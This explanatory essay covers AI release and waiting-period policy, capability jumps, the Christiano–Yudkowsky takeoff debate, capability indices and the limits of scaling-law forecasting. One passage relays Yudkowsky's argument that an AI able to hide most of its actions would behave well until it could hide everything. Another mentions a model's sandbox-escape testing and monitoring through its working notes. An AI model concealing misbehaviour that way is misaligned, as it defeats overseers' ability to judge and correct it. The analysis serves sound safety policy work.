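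The table overstates the effect of Anthropic's rule, because the rule keeps only the new model out of capabilities research and staff can still use the old one. Suppose the next model would take 45 days to build with the new model's help and 60 days with the old model's. During a 14-day wait, the lab would complete 14/60 of the work with the old model, so the next model would arrive only three and a half days late. A 90-day wait would delay it by 15 days, because the lab would finish it with the old model on day 60, before the wait ended.

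Now suppose the jump is much larger, so that the same work would take 180 days with the old model. The 14-day wait then delays the next model by 10.5 days, and the 90-day wait delays it by 67.5. A waiting period therefore slows a lab more after a large gain in research ability than after a small one, even if nobody measures the gain. None of the release policies discussed so far does this.

The example also supports the objection that 14 days is too short. Unless the new model is far better at research than the old one, Anthropic will lose only a few days per generation, which won't slow the frontier much. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports Amodei's reply that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. The delay is still a useful safety check, because staff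 would have two weeks to study the model before it influenced the next one, compared with the 24-hour review Anthropic held before opening Mythos Preview to wide internal use.

### Which models would have to wait

A legally required wait would be of little use if lawmakers applied it to "significantly more powerful" models without defining that phrase. They would have to specify how much more powerful a model must be, and compared with which model.

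If lawmakers compared each model with the one before it, a lab could avoid the wait by dividing a large gain into small updates. If the wait applied to gains of five points or more, for example, three updates of three points each would avoid it, although together they add nine points. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. The second update would then be six points ahead and would have to wait.

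Comparing each model with its lab's trend would also work badly. A lab that had been speeding up for a year would have a steep trend, so its next model might look ordinary just when a wait was most useful. And if lawmakers compared each model with the best in the industry, only the leader would have to wait, while the lab in second place could immediately use every new model to help it catch up.

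The most workable definition of a capability jump would probably require a model to reach a fixed minimum level of capability and to exceed, by a set amount, the lab's last model that completed a waiting period. The minimum would spare small developers whose models aren't dangerous. The law would also have to cover snapshots from training. Otherwise a lab could use a nearly finished model for research and start the 14 or 90 days only when it declared the training complete.

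### Checking a private delay

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. The one piece of supporting evidence is Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, filed on 26 October, which had already disclosed that the company had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

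The prospectus can't show whether Anthropic would have been ready in November anyway. One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accuses the company of missing its schedule and calling the result moral restraint. If training does start six weeks later, Anthropic can use the time for security work whatever its motive. The motive matters more for predicting whether Anthropic will wait again when it is ready and a rival is about to overtake it.

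Anthropic's public statements about its own speed also call for caution. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of that report, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup just below twofold, and it considered a ​higher figure than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was defensible, but it would have led readers to think Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was. METR could point this out only because Anthropic had shown it the private report. Embedded evaluators could check training dates and the use of new models in a similar way.

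### Where safety research ends

Without the exemption for safety research, staff couldn't use the new model to test safeguards or study its behaviour, and they would lose some of the benefit of the wait. But much safety research also makes models more capable. A model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell, and a tool that finds errors in a model's code can help monitor that model or train a better one.

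Anthropic decides for itself which projects count as safety work. The essay suggests that an evaluator could judge this, but Tech Trenches objects that the essay doesn't commit anyone to keeping or publishing a log of which projects used the new model. Such a log would be fairly easy to keep and would show at least the obvious violations. A stricter rule could let safety researchers use the new model but keep their results out of the next model's training until the wait is over. That might delay some useful safety improvements, though by only two weeks under the current rule.

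Evaluators could also look at the results over a longer period. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Among other things, they want data on whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If a lab claimed to use its new model mostly for safety during each wait, but capabilities kept advancing faster than safety, outsiders would have reason to doubt the claim.

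### The gap between the lab and the public

Anthropic restricts the public's access to new frontier models much more than its own staff's. It withholds them from general release until the classifiers are good enough, however long that takes, but it can use a new model to build the next one after 14 days. Critics of withholding can fairly say that this widens the capability overhang. If the lab gains two points a month, a six-month hold on release creates a 12-point gap between its models and the public's, and an internal wait that slows research by a tenth reduces that gap only to 10.8 points.

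The gap also makes it harder for outsiders to see how fast AI is improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one large step at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration becomes clear only with METR's data on unreleased models. A lab that holds back a model could therefore publish its test scores, so the public at least knows what exists.

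Anthropic has a reason for treating outsiders and staff differently. It paused releases because its classifiers weren't good enough to stop misuse, and its employees are much less likely than anonymous users to attack a hospital. Limiting public access is the right response to that danger, but it doesn't slow a model that is helping to build its successor. Anthropic's delay to pretraining addresses that problem more directly, but it is a single delay of six weeks or more. The internal wait applies to every new frontier model and lasts only 14 days. If Anthropic wants to keep the gap between what staff and outsiders can use from growing during its release hold, it will need a longer internal wait.

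## Whether capability gains come gradually or in jumps

All four positions on release depend partly on whether capability gains usually come gradually or in jumps, because a lab plans for its next model using what it learned from the last one.

Suppose a lab expects its next model to be ten points better than its last, on the same 100-point scale as before. If progress is smooth, the gain might be nine points or eleven, and the old plan will need only small changes. The lab can make its tests a little harder, retrain its classifiers on recent misuse and keep its schedule. If the gain is forty points, the tests may be too easy to measure it, and the classifiers may miss kinds of misuse that no earlier model made possible. The lab would find this out only after training the model, or perhaps only after releasing it.

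The French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks. Today, a lab that discovers one can block it in the next version. If models improved fast enough, a lab might have to find every jailbreak before release, because the model could become too powerful to modify safely afterwards.

CeSIA also separates continuity from speed, since progress can be very fast without any jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes such a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Progress is smooth throughout this forecast, but a lab that released one model a year would go from the 20 percent level to significantly superhuman AI in about four releases, each an enormous jump over the one before.

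### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gave the best-known defence of gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the earlier AI will already have transformed the economy and military power almost as much.

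Christiano offered a test of his view that takeoff will be "slow". If he is right, world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3 percent growth a year, and doubling in four years requires about 19 percent. His "slow" takeoff would therefore still be extremely fast by ordinary standards, but the world would have several years of obvious upheaval before the fastest phase.

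He argues that if it is worth spending some large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it was probably worth spending half as much six months earlier on one that could only transform it, because the developer would have earned six months of huge profits. He expects people to see powerful AI coming and invest heavily, so nobody should find a large opportunity that others have missed.

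Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn that AI could destroy humanity, answered the essay section by section in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which also includes a conversation between the two. He accepts that every breakthrough has precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95 percent of the technology may have less than 10 percent of the effect. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had most of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo added only a little to known techniques, yet it broke the trend in playing strength.

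Yudkowsky's clearest example is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces on average *k* new ones. If the reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 10,000 generations there are practically none left when *k* is 0.999, but about 22 million when *k* is 1.001. He thinks AI that improves itself could behave like this, with gains that die out just below some level of ability and compound just above it. Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees about the order, but thinks the mediocre period could last only a month, or even an hour.

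Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to learn from human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never developed anything close to our technology. Christiano argues that humans could leap ahead because evolution was not selecting for usefulness, and a trait can change very quickly when nothing is optimising it. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expects them to improve it steadily. Yudkowsky thinks the leap reflects the nature of intelligence itself. A few genetic changes to an ape made its descendants capable in a huge number of new fields, so a small change to an AI design might do the same, whatever the designer was aiming at.

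Christiano and Yudkowsky expect different warnings. Christiano predicts that very profitable and disruptive AI will come years before the most dangerous kind. Yudkowsky predicts that world output will stay near its trend until a sudden catastrophe, because regulation and slow adoption will limit how much weaker AI affects the economy. He expects the decisive system to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. If he is right, staging the public release would not reduce the worst danger, and only slowing work inside the lab could help.

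He adds that a model's good behaviour can change abruptly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it misbehaves. A lab that had watched the weaker model behave well for a year would therefore have learned very little about how the stronger one would behave.

For the years before that, the two men struggled to find anything to bet on, because both mostly forecast by extending existing trends. They did disagree about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave a much smaller one. It happened in July 2025. This counts only slightly in Yudkowsky's favor, because he also thought it unlikely, and Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect.

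Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano is certain of his broader view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, which is high enough that a lab should plan for it.

### Jumps in older technologies

Christiano says that progress that depends on one secret ingredient is historically uncommon. The research group AI Impacts (2015) began collecting cases of sudden jumps in technology to check how often they happen and to help judge whether AI might make one on its way to human-level ability.

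The researchers extend a past trend and calculate how many years of progress at the old rate a single event delivered. If the record length of a ship had been growing by one metre a year and a new ship beat the record by 30 metres, that would be a 30-year discontinuity. They count discontinuities of more than ten years as substantial and those of more than a hundred as large.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends. AI Impacts found ten events that clearly added more than a century of progress to at least one trend, and another five that clearly added between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which also counts less certain cases, lists 88 substantial discontinuities, 39 of them large, from 63 events. The number of events is more useful than the number of discontinuities, because one invention can break several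 trends and a researcher can always define more trends.

In these cases, whether progress looks like a jump depends heavily on the choice of measure. AI Impacts found at least seven substantial jumps in the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic, two of them equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. By contrast, penicillin produced no ten-year jump in US deaths from syphilis. The size of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped repeatedly between 1637 and 1876 when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but those jumps look much less surprising against a hyperbolic trend, which allows the growth rate to rise.

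These counts show that large jumps sometimes happen, but a lab can't use them to estimate how likely its next model is to show a jump in capability. AI Impacts mostly investigated trends that looked likely to contain discontinuities, so the counts overstate how common jumps are in technology generally.

The ten-year standard is also of little use for AI, which improves much faster than warships did. For a release, the important comparison is between the gain and the time people need to respond. A jump of seven months ahead of trend would be far too small for AI Impacts to count, but it could use up all the time a lab had set aside for building safeguards.

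### The trend lines of 2025 and 2026

The broadest current measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It estimates how hard each test is and how capable each model is, and places both on one scale. The index can therefore track progress for years, even though individual tests keep becoming too easy for models.

On this index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calculates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. Epoch's later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. So the trend became steeper once, in 2024, and the best scores have stayed close to the new line since.

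METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. These are METR's figures for a 50 percent success rate.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
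| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, compared with more than six months over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Other estimates, which use slightly different measures, put the recent doubling time closer to four months.

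We can't tell from the last row of the table whether Mythos Preview was a jump. Anthropic released it 61 days after Opus 4.6. If horizons double every 89 days, they should have grown from 12 hours to about 19 in that time, or to about 17 if they double in a little over four months. METR's estimate of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with a model just below the trend or far above it, and METR calls any measurement over 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long.

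The UK AI Security Institute applies a similar method to cyberattacks, using tasks that experts have timed. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the length of tasks models can complete was already doubling in a matter of months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026) both exceeded this trend. Because two companies' models did so in the same month, a secret method at one lab is an unlikely explanation.

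### The size of Mythos Preview's gain

Anthropic measured the gain with its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI, which adds many internal tests to Epoch's public data, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. The company took only the models that advanced its own frontier, drew one line through those before a chosen break and another through those after it, and divided the second slope by the first. It did this with the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Progress after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before it, depending on where the break was.

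That range is wide for two reasons. Each line is fitted to a handful of models, so moving one model from the first line to the second changes both slopes. Most of the tests were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score has large error bars.

The AI critic Gary Marcus claimed that Mythos Preview was near trend on ECI. His claim and Anthropic's result can both be true, because Anthropic compared the model with its own earlier models, on its own mix of tests. The same model can look ordinary against the industry's public trend. A line from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, rising at 15 points a year, reaches 160 in April 2026, when OpenAI's best model scored about 162. If a lab that was behind the leaders catches up, its own trend line bends upwards while the industry's barely moves.

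When a lab is deciding on a release, the industry's trend is more useful than its own for predicting what outsiders will soon be able to do anyway, because it includes the models that rivals are about to ship. To judge whether its tests and staff are keeping up, the lab is better off looking at its own trend.

Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, made without much help from the AI models of the time. It interviewed the people involved but published no details because the research is sensitive. It also surveyed its technical staff, who felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The company estimates this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, since research also needs computing power to test ideas. Doubling the pace through staff productivity alone would take a productivity gain about ten times as large.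 Anthropic also followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than people had first thought.

If this account is right, a few human insights pushed one lab well above its own trend, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of progress better than Christiano's. But the gain was modest, and rivals had comparable general scores at about the same time, as Christiano would expect.

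In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the faster pace would continue. METR's October assessment suggests it did, since Anthropic's scores had for a year been rising about twice as fast as before. A lasting change of pace calls for a different response than a single jump does. After one jump, a lab can hold back one model until its safeguards are ready and then return to its usual schedule. If the pace has doubled, the lab's safeguards will fall behind again with the next model unless it also builds them twice as fast.

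### Five times the trend for three months

A lab could use the measured pace of progress as a formal trigger for stronger precautions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a trigger that every company could share. The proposal covers only the automation of AI research, for which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already have thresholds that mention the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold is two years of progress in one year. OpenAI's is an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's refers to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates.

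The first two are similar. At twice the normal speed, a lab gains an extra year of progress in one year. At five times the normal speed, it gains four extra months of progress each month, so it gains the same extra year in three months. Anterola and colleagues therefore set the common threshold at AI speeding up progress to at least five times the trend rate for at least three months.

To apply it, take the score *C* and the release date *t* of a company's new model and of an earlier one:

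r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate r₀ and the two models are at least three months apart. If the company's previous best model is less than three months older than the new one, the new model is compared with an older model instead. The baseline comes from a fixed period, such as 2024, so that it doesn't rise as a lab speeds up.

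Opus 4.6 was only two months older than Mythos Preview, too recent for the three-month condition, so Anterola and colleagues compare Mythos Preview with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. They read the scores off the chart in Anthropic's system card. Mythos Preview gained 16 points over Opus 4.5 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's models gained 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below five. Even against Opus 4.6, the ratio is only 3.29.

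They do not calculate OpenAI's rate of improvement, but it can be roughly estimated from the public index. OpenAI's best score rose from about 162 in April 2026 to 167 with Astra in September, a rate of roughly 14 points a year.

| | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Index | Anthropic's own | Epoch's public index |
| Compared with | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | OpenAI's best model of April 2026 |
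| Gain in points | 16 | About 5 |
| Gain per year | 43.6 | About 14 |
| Baseline per year | 16.4 | About 14 |
| Ratio to baseline | 2.66 | About 1 |
| Score needed to cross | 175 | About 187 |

The baseline for Astra is the industry's recent trend. Using OpenAI's own progress from GPT-4 to o1 instead, a little over 9 points a year, raises the ratio to about 1.5. The conclusion doesn't change, because Astra would still have needed a score of about 179.

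Outsiders can easily check the rule, but five times the trend is a very high threshold. A lab that ran at 4.9 times its old pace for a whole year would gain almost four extra years of progress without reaching it, while Anthropic's threshold is one extra year. The two thresholds are equal over exactly three months, but over any longer period the five-times rule requires more extra progress. Anterola and colleagues present their rule as a minimum, so a company can set a stricter one.

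Measuring the extra progress would give a more useful warning than reporting only that a threshold was not crossed. At its old pace, Anthropic would have gained about 6 points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. It gained 16, and the other 10 would have taken a little over seven months at that pace. By this measure, Mythos Preview was more than halfway to the extra year of progress that both companies' thresholds imply.

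The rule's designers acknowledge other weaknesses. A company could delay a release to make its progress look slower, so auditors may need the date on which a model became available inside the company. The score also doesn't show why progress sped up, so an acceleration might be wrongly attributed to AI when the company simply bought more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress deserves extra caution whatever its cause, because it leaves less time to deal with every other danger. This is a good reason to act on the score before anyone has settled the cause.

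The rule also doesn't account for what Mythos Preview can add to the next model, because its score measures only the work that went into building it.

### On trend overall, ahead in one skill

Astra was an ordinary model by this rule, but it was the first that OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity. A lab that based its precautions only on general progress would have released it like any other update.

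A dangerous gain can go unnoticed in an index of general capability because the index combines many skills. If 19 of 20 skills improve by 5 points and hacking improves by 60, their simple average rises by 7.75 points, only 2.75 more than if hacking had also improved by 5. That difference could easily be mistaken for noise. ECI weights its tests in a more complicated way, but a large gain on a few of them still raises the total only a little.

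Even within cybersecurity, the size of a jump depends on the test. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. The gain was much larger on a test of turning Firefox flaws into working attacks, which Opus 4.6 had almost always failed to do. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still beat its predecessors when Anthropic removed those. It could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so its results overstate what the model could do to an ordinary user.

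The gains also had limits. In outside tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But it failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a closed test environment). Anyone planning from the company-network result alone would have overestimated the threat to a power plant.

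A long attack can go from nearly impossible to likely while the skills behind it improve only slightly. Anterola and colleagues treat an attack as a chain in which every necessary step has to succeed, so the chance of completing it is the product of each step's chance of success. One test they rely on simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. If every step had the same chance of success, the chance of completing all 32 would be as follows.

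| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3 percent |
| 95 percent | 19 percent |
| 98 percent | 52 percent |
| 99 percent | 72 percent |

GPT-5.5 completed this attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six, although Mythos Preview had managed only three in an earlier round of testing. In the simplified model, two out of ten corresponds to a success rate of about 95 percent per step, and six out of ten to about 98 percent. These estimates are rough because real steps differ in difficulty and ten attempts is a small sample. But the example shows how the underlying skill can improve gradually, as Christiano expects, while its effect jumps, as Yudkowsky expects.

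Anterola and colleagues set a separate threshold for cyberattacks, which a model meets if it completes the whole 32-step attack even once. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both meet it, although Mythos Preview is well below the threshold for the pace of progress. A lab needs to measure both, because it can learn from the pace of general progress that time is getting short, but it can learn that a model has become dangerous only by testing the particular skill.

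Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever developers are trying to improve, but he says that other features of a technology change rapidly all the time. Developers try to make models better at writing software because customers pay for that. If skill at breaking into computers is largely a by-product, as Platformer's account of Mythos Preview suggests, then even someone who accepts Christiano's theory should expect that skill to improve in jumps.

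## How far a lab can foresee a new model's abilities

If hacking skill tends to improve in jumps, a lab would want to know about the next jump before it trains the model, while there is still time to build safeguards. Labs can already make very accurate forecasts of a model's average error when it predicts text, but they are much worse at using that number to predict what the model will be able to do.

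### What a scaling law predicts

A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that really came next, the larger its error. Researchers call the average error the model's loss. To forecast it, a lab trains a series of small models, fits a formula to their losses and extends the curve to the large model it wants to build. This formula is a scaling law. OpenAI used the following one for GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*:

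L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the computing power used in training. The lab estimates a, b and c from the small models. Since b is negative, the loss falls as C grows. The last term, c, is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, because no one could guess every next word of a text.

Suppose that a is 0.4, b is −0.05 and c is 0.5, and that C is 1 for the planned model. A test run with a ten-thousandth of the computing power then has a loss of 1.13, and the formula predicts 0.90 for the full model. Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 11 percent of the loss above the floor of 0.5. The lab would need about 315 times as much computing power to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.80 without changing anything else. These numbers are invented, but a lab can do the same calculation before it commits to a very expensive run.

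Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI very accurately forecast the model's final loss, using models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. It measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data.

OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with up to 1,000 times less computing power. For this it looked at the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems:

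−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

If a model goes from solving a problem once in 10,000 tries to once in 100, its ordinary score hardly changes. On a logarithmic scale the improvement is large, so the lab can see progress long before the model is useful for the task. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions for GPT-4 before training ended. The predictions were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

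The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and fitted the curve only to problems that every model solved at least once in many tries. The abilities that worry a safety team are often more like those 15 problems. If no small model has ever broken into a well-defended network, the lab can't fit a curve to predict whether a larger model will.

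A lab that extends a clear trend can get even the direction of change wrong. Models had been getting worse as they grew at a task called Hindsight Neglect, which involves judging whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 reversed that trend.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) described this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities a year before GPT-4's launch. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic and included Dario Amodei, collected examples from other labs' models. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 percent. Google's code-writing models barely improved as their size grew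 about a hundredfold, then went from 6 to 13 percent on one measure when their size doubled.

Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, since a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. Any one task makes up a tiny part of everything a model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance changes smoothly. They also point out that a lab may not know most of a model's abilities even after training, because some appear only when somebody tries the right input. For example, the makers of the game AI Dungeon had trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-playing, and players found ways to make it discuss any topic.

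The term "emergent abilities" and its usual definition come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their claim that nonlinear or discontinuous measures produce the apparent jumps, while linear or continuous ones show smooth and predictable change. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that if a skill x improves steadily but the test reports x^n, the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. For the 32-step attack on a company network, n is 32 if the steps are independent and equally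 hard.

Forecasters can make better predictions by measuring the success rate per step and extrapolating from that. But even if they could have predicted the jump this way, it still suddenly changes what an attacker can do, such as using the model to break into a hospital's network.

The forecast also has to be very precise. If a lab predicts 95 percent success per step and is off by up to two points, the chance of a complete attack could be anywhere from 10 to 38 percent. Tests that score only complete attacks are a poor substitute, as the table shows.

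| Success per step | Success over 32 steps | Chance that ten test attempts all fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.08 percent | 99 percent | 8 percent |
| 90 percent | 3 percent | 71 percent | 97 percent |
| 95 percent | 19 percent | 12 percent | Over 99 percent |
| 98 percent | 52 percent | Under 0.1 percent | Over 99 percent |

If a model has a 90 percent chance of completing each step of a long attack, a lab that runs ten tests will probably see no successes. An attacker who can try 100 times will almost certainly succeed, at least if nobody notices the first few dozen attempts. A lab should therefore record how far each attempt gets, as well as whether it reaches the end.

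Scoring doesn't explain every jump. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some could be genuine. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on certain tasks, models improve only once their loss falls below a particular level, even when the scoring is continuous. Loss would be a useful warning sign if a lab knew the level for each ability in advance, but labs learn the level from models that have already passed it.

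Chance also affects whether a model learns a task. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random seed, which sets things like the model's starting weights. On some tasks the runs split into two groups, those that learned the task and those that failed, and the share that learned it grew smoothly with model size. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a sudden breakthrough even though the probability of success had been rising gradually.

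*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) finds that abilities also appear abruptly and at random points within a single training run. An ability appears when the model learns which earlier parts of the text it must attend to for the task. The study covered ten runs at each of five model sizes, but the largest model had 410 million parameters, so the result may not carry over to frontier models. If it does, luck should matter most for abilities that a model is only just big enough to learn, including any dangerous ability that no earlier model had.

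### Predicting task scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores on a particular test are often hard to predict. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, scores fell as models got larger, fluctuated, showed no clear trend or improved suddenly.

Small differences in method also mattered. A second study included ten of the same tasks. On one of them, a test of common sense, the results followed a clean curve in the second study but rose and fell in the first. Another task seemed to have no trend because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. The three researchers expect that better techniques may solve some of these problems, and warn that a lab must check whether a task scales predictably before relying on a forecast for it.

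Some newer methods use more information than the average loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on a model's loss on individual tokens and its accuracy so far. Across 66 tasks, the network predicts later accuracy 44 percent better on average than a standard formula. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) from the first 80,000 steps of a run to forecast accuracy at step 1.4 million, after about 18 times as much computing.

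With methods like these, a lab could judge fairly early how a training run is going. But the methods rely on results from tasks that models have already attempted, and a forecast that is 44 percent better than an unreliable one may still be unreliable.

Poor technique may explain some of the earlier failures. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the loss of a 268-million-parameter model from models with 4 to 34 million. The forecast's accuracy depended mainly on how thoroughly they tuned the training settings, such as how fast a model learns. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't fit a usable scaling law. With 64 they got a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one. They warn that small errors grow when researchers extend the curve to larger models, so they trust small experiments more for comparing designs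 than for predicting an exact loss.

They also rely on other researchers' finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, as long as their pretraining data is the same. The data may stay roughly the same within one lab for a while, but it differs between labs, which is a difficulty for a proposal OpenAI made in November.

### Pachocki's curve

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Labs usually keep such figures secret. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen in training.

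The differences look tiny. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each figure can be converted into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37 percent | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40 percent | GPT-4 could reason usefully in written steps |
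| Below 0.8 | Over 45 percent | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47 percent | A model began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | Further new abilities, as yet unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that once it switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about came one after another. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

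He also acknowledges the curve's limits as a predictor, saying that it wasn't at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI may not even be testing for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point more bluntly, writing that "not one soul" had predicted which abilities would appear at which levels.

An earlier forecast by Pachocki shows how much a well-informed insider can foresee. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, he told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. Results in mathematics and cybersecurity since then have largely matched his forecast. A safety team that heard it would have known to expect large improvements, but not which tests to write.

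### A common limit on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to test models in the next range and how to challenge the safety arguments for them before anyone uses them. He also wants common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not go past the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's monitoring, which depends on reading a model's working notes. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he named no first limit and no date. He expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 but did not propose that range as the limit (Exame, 2026).

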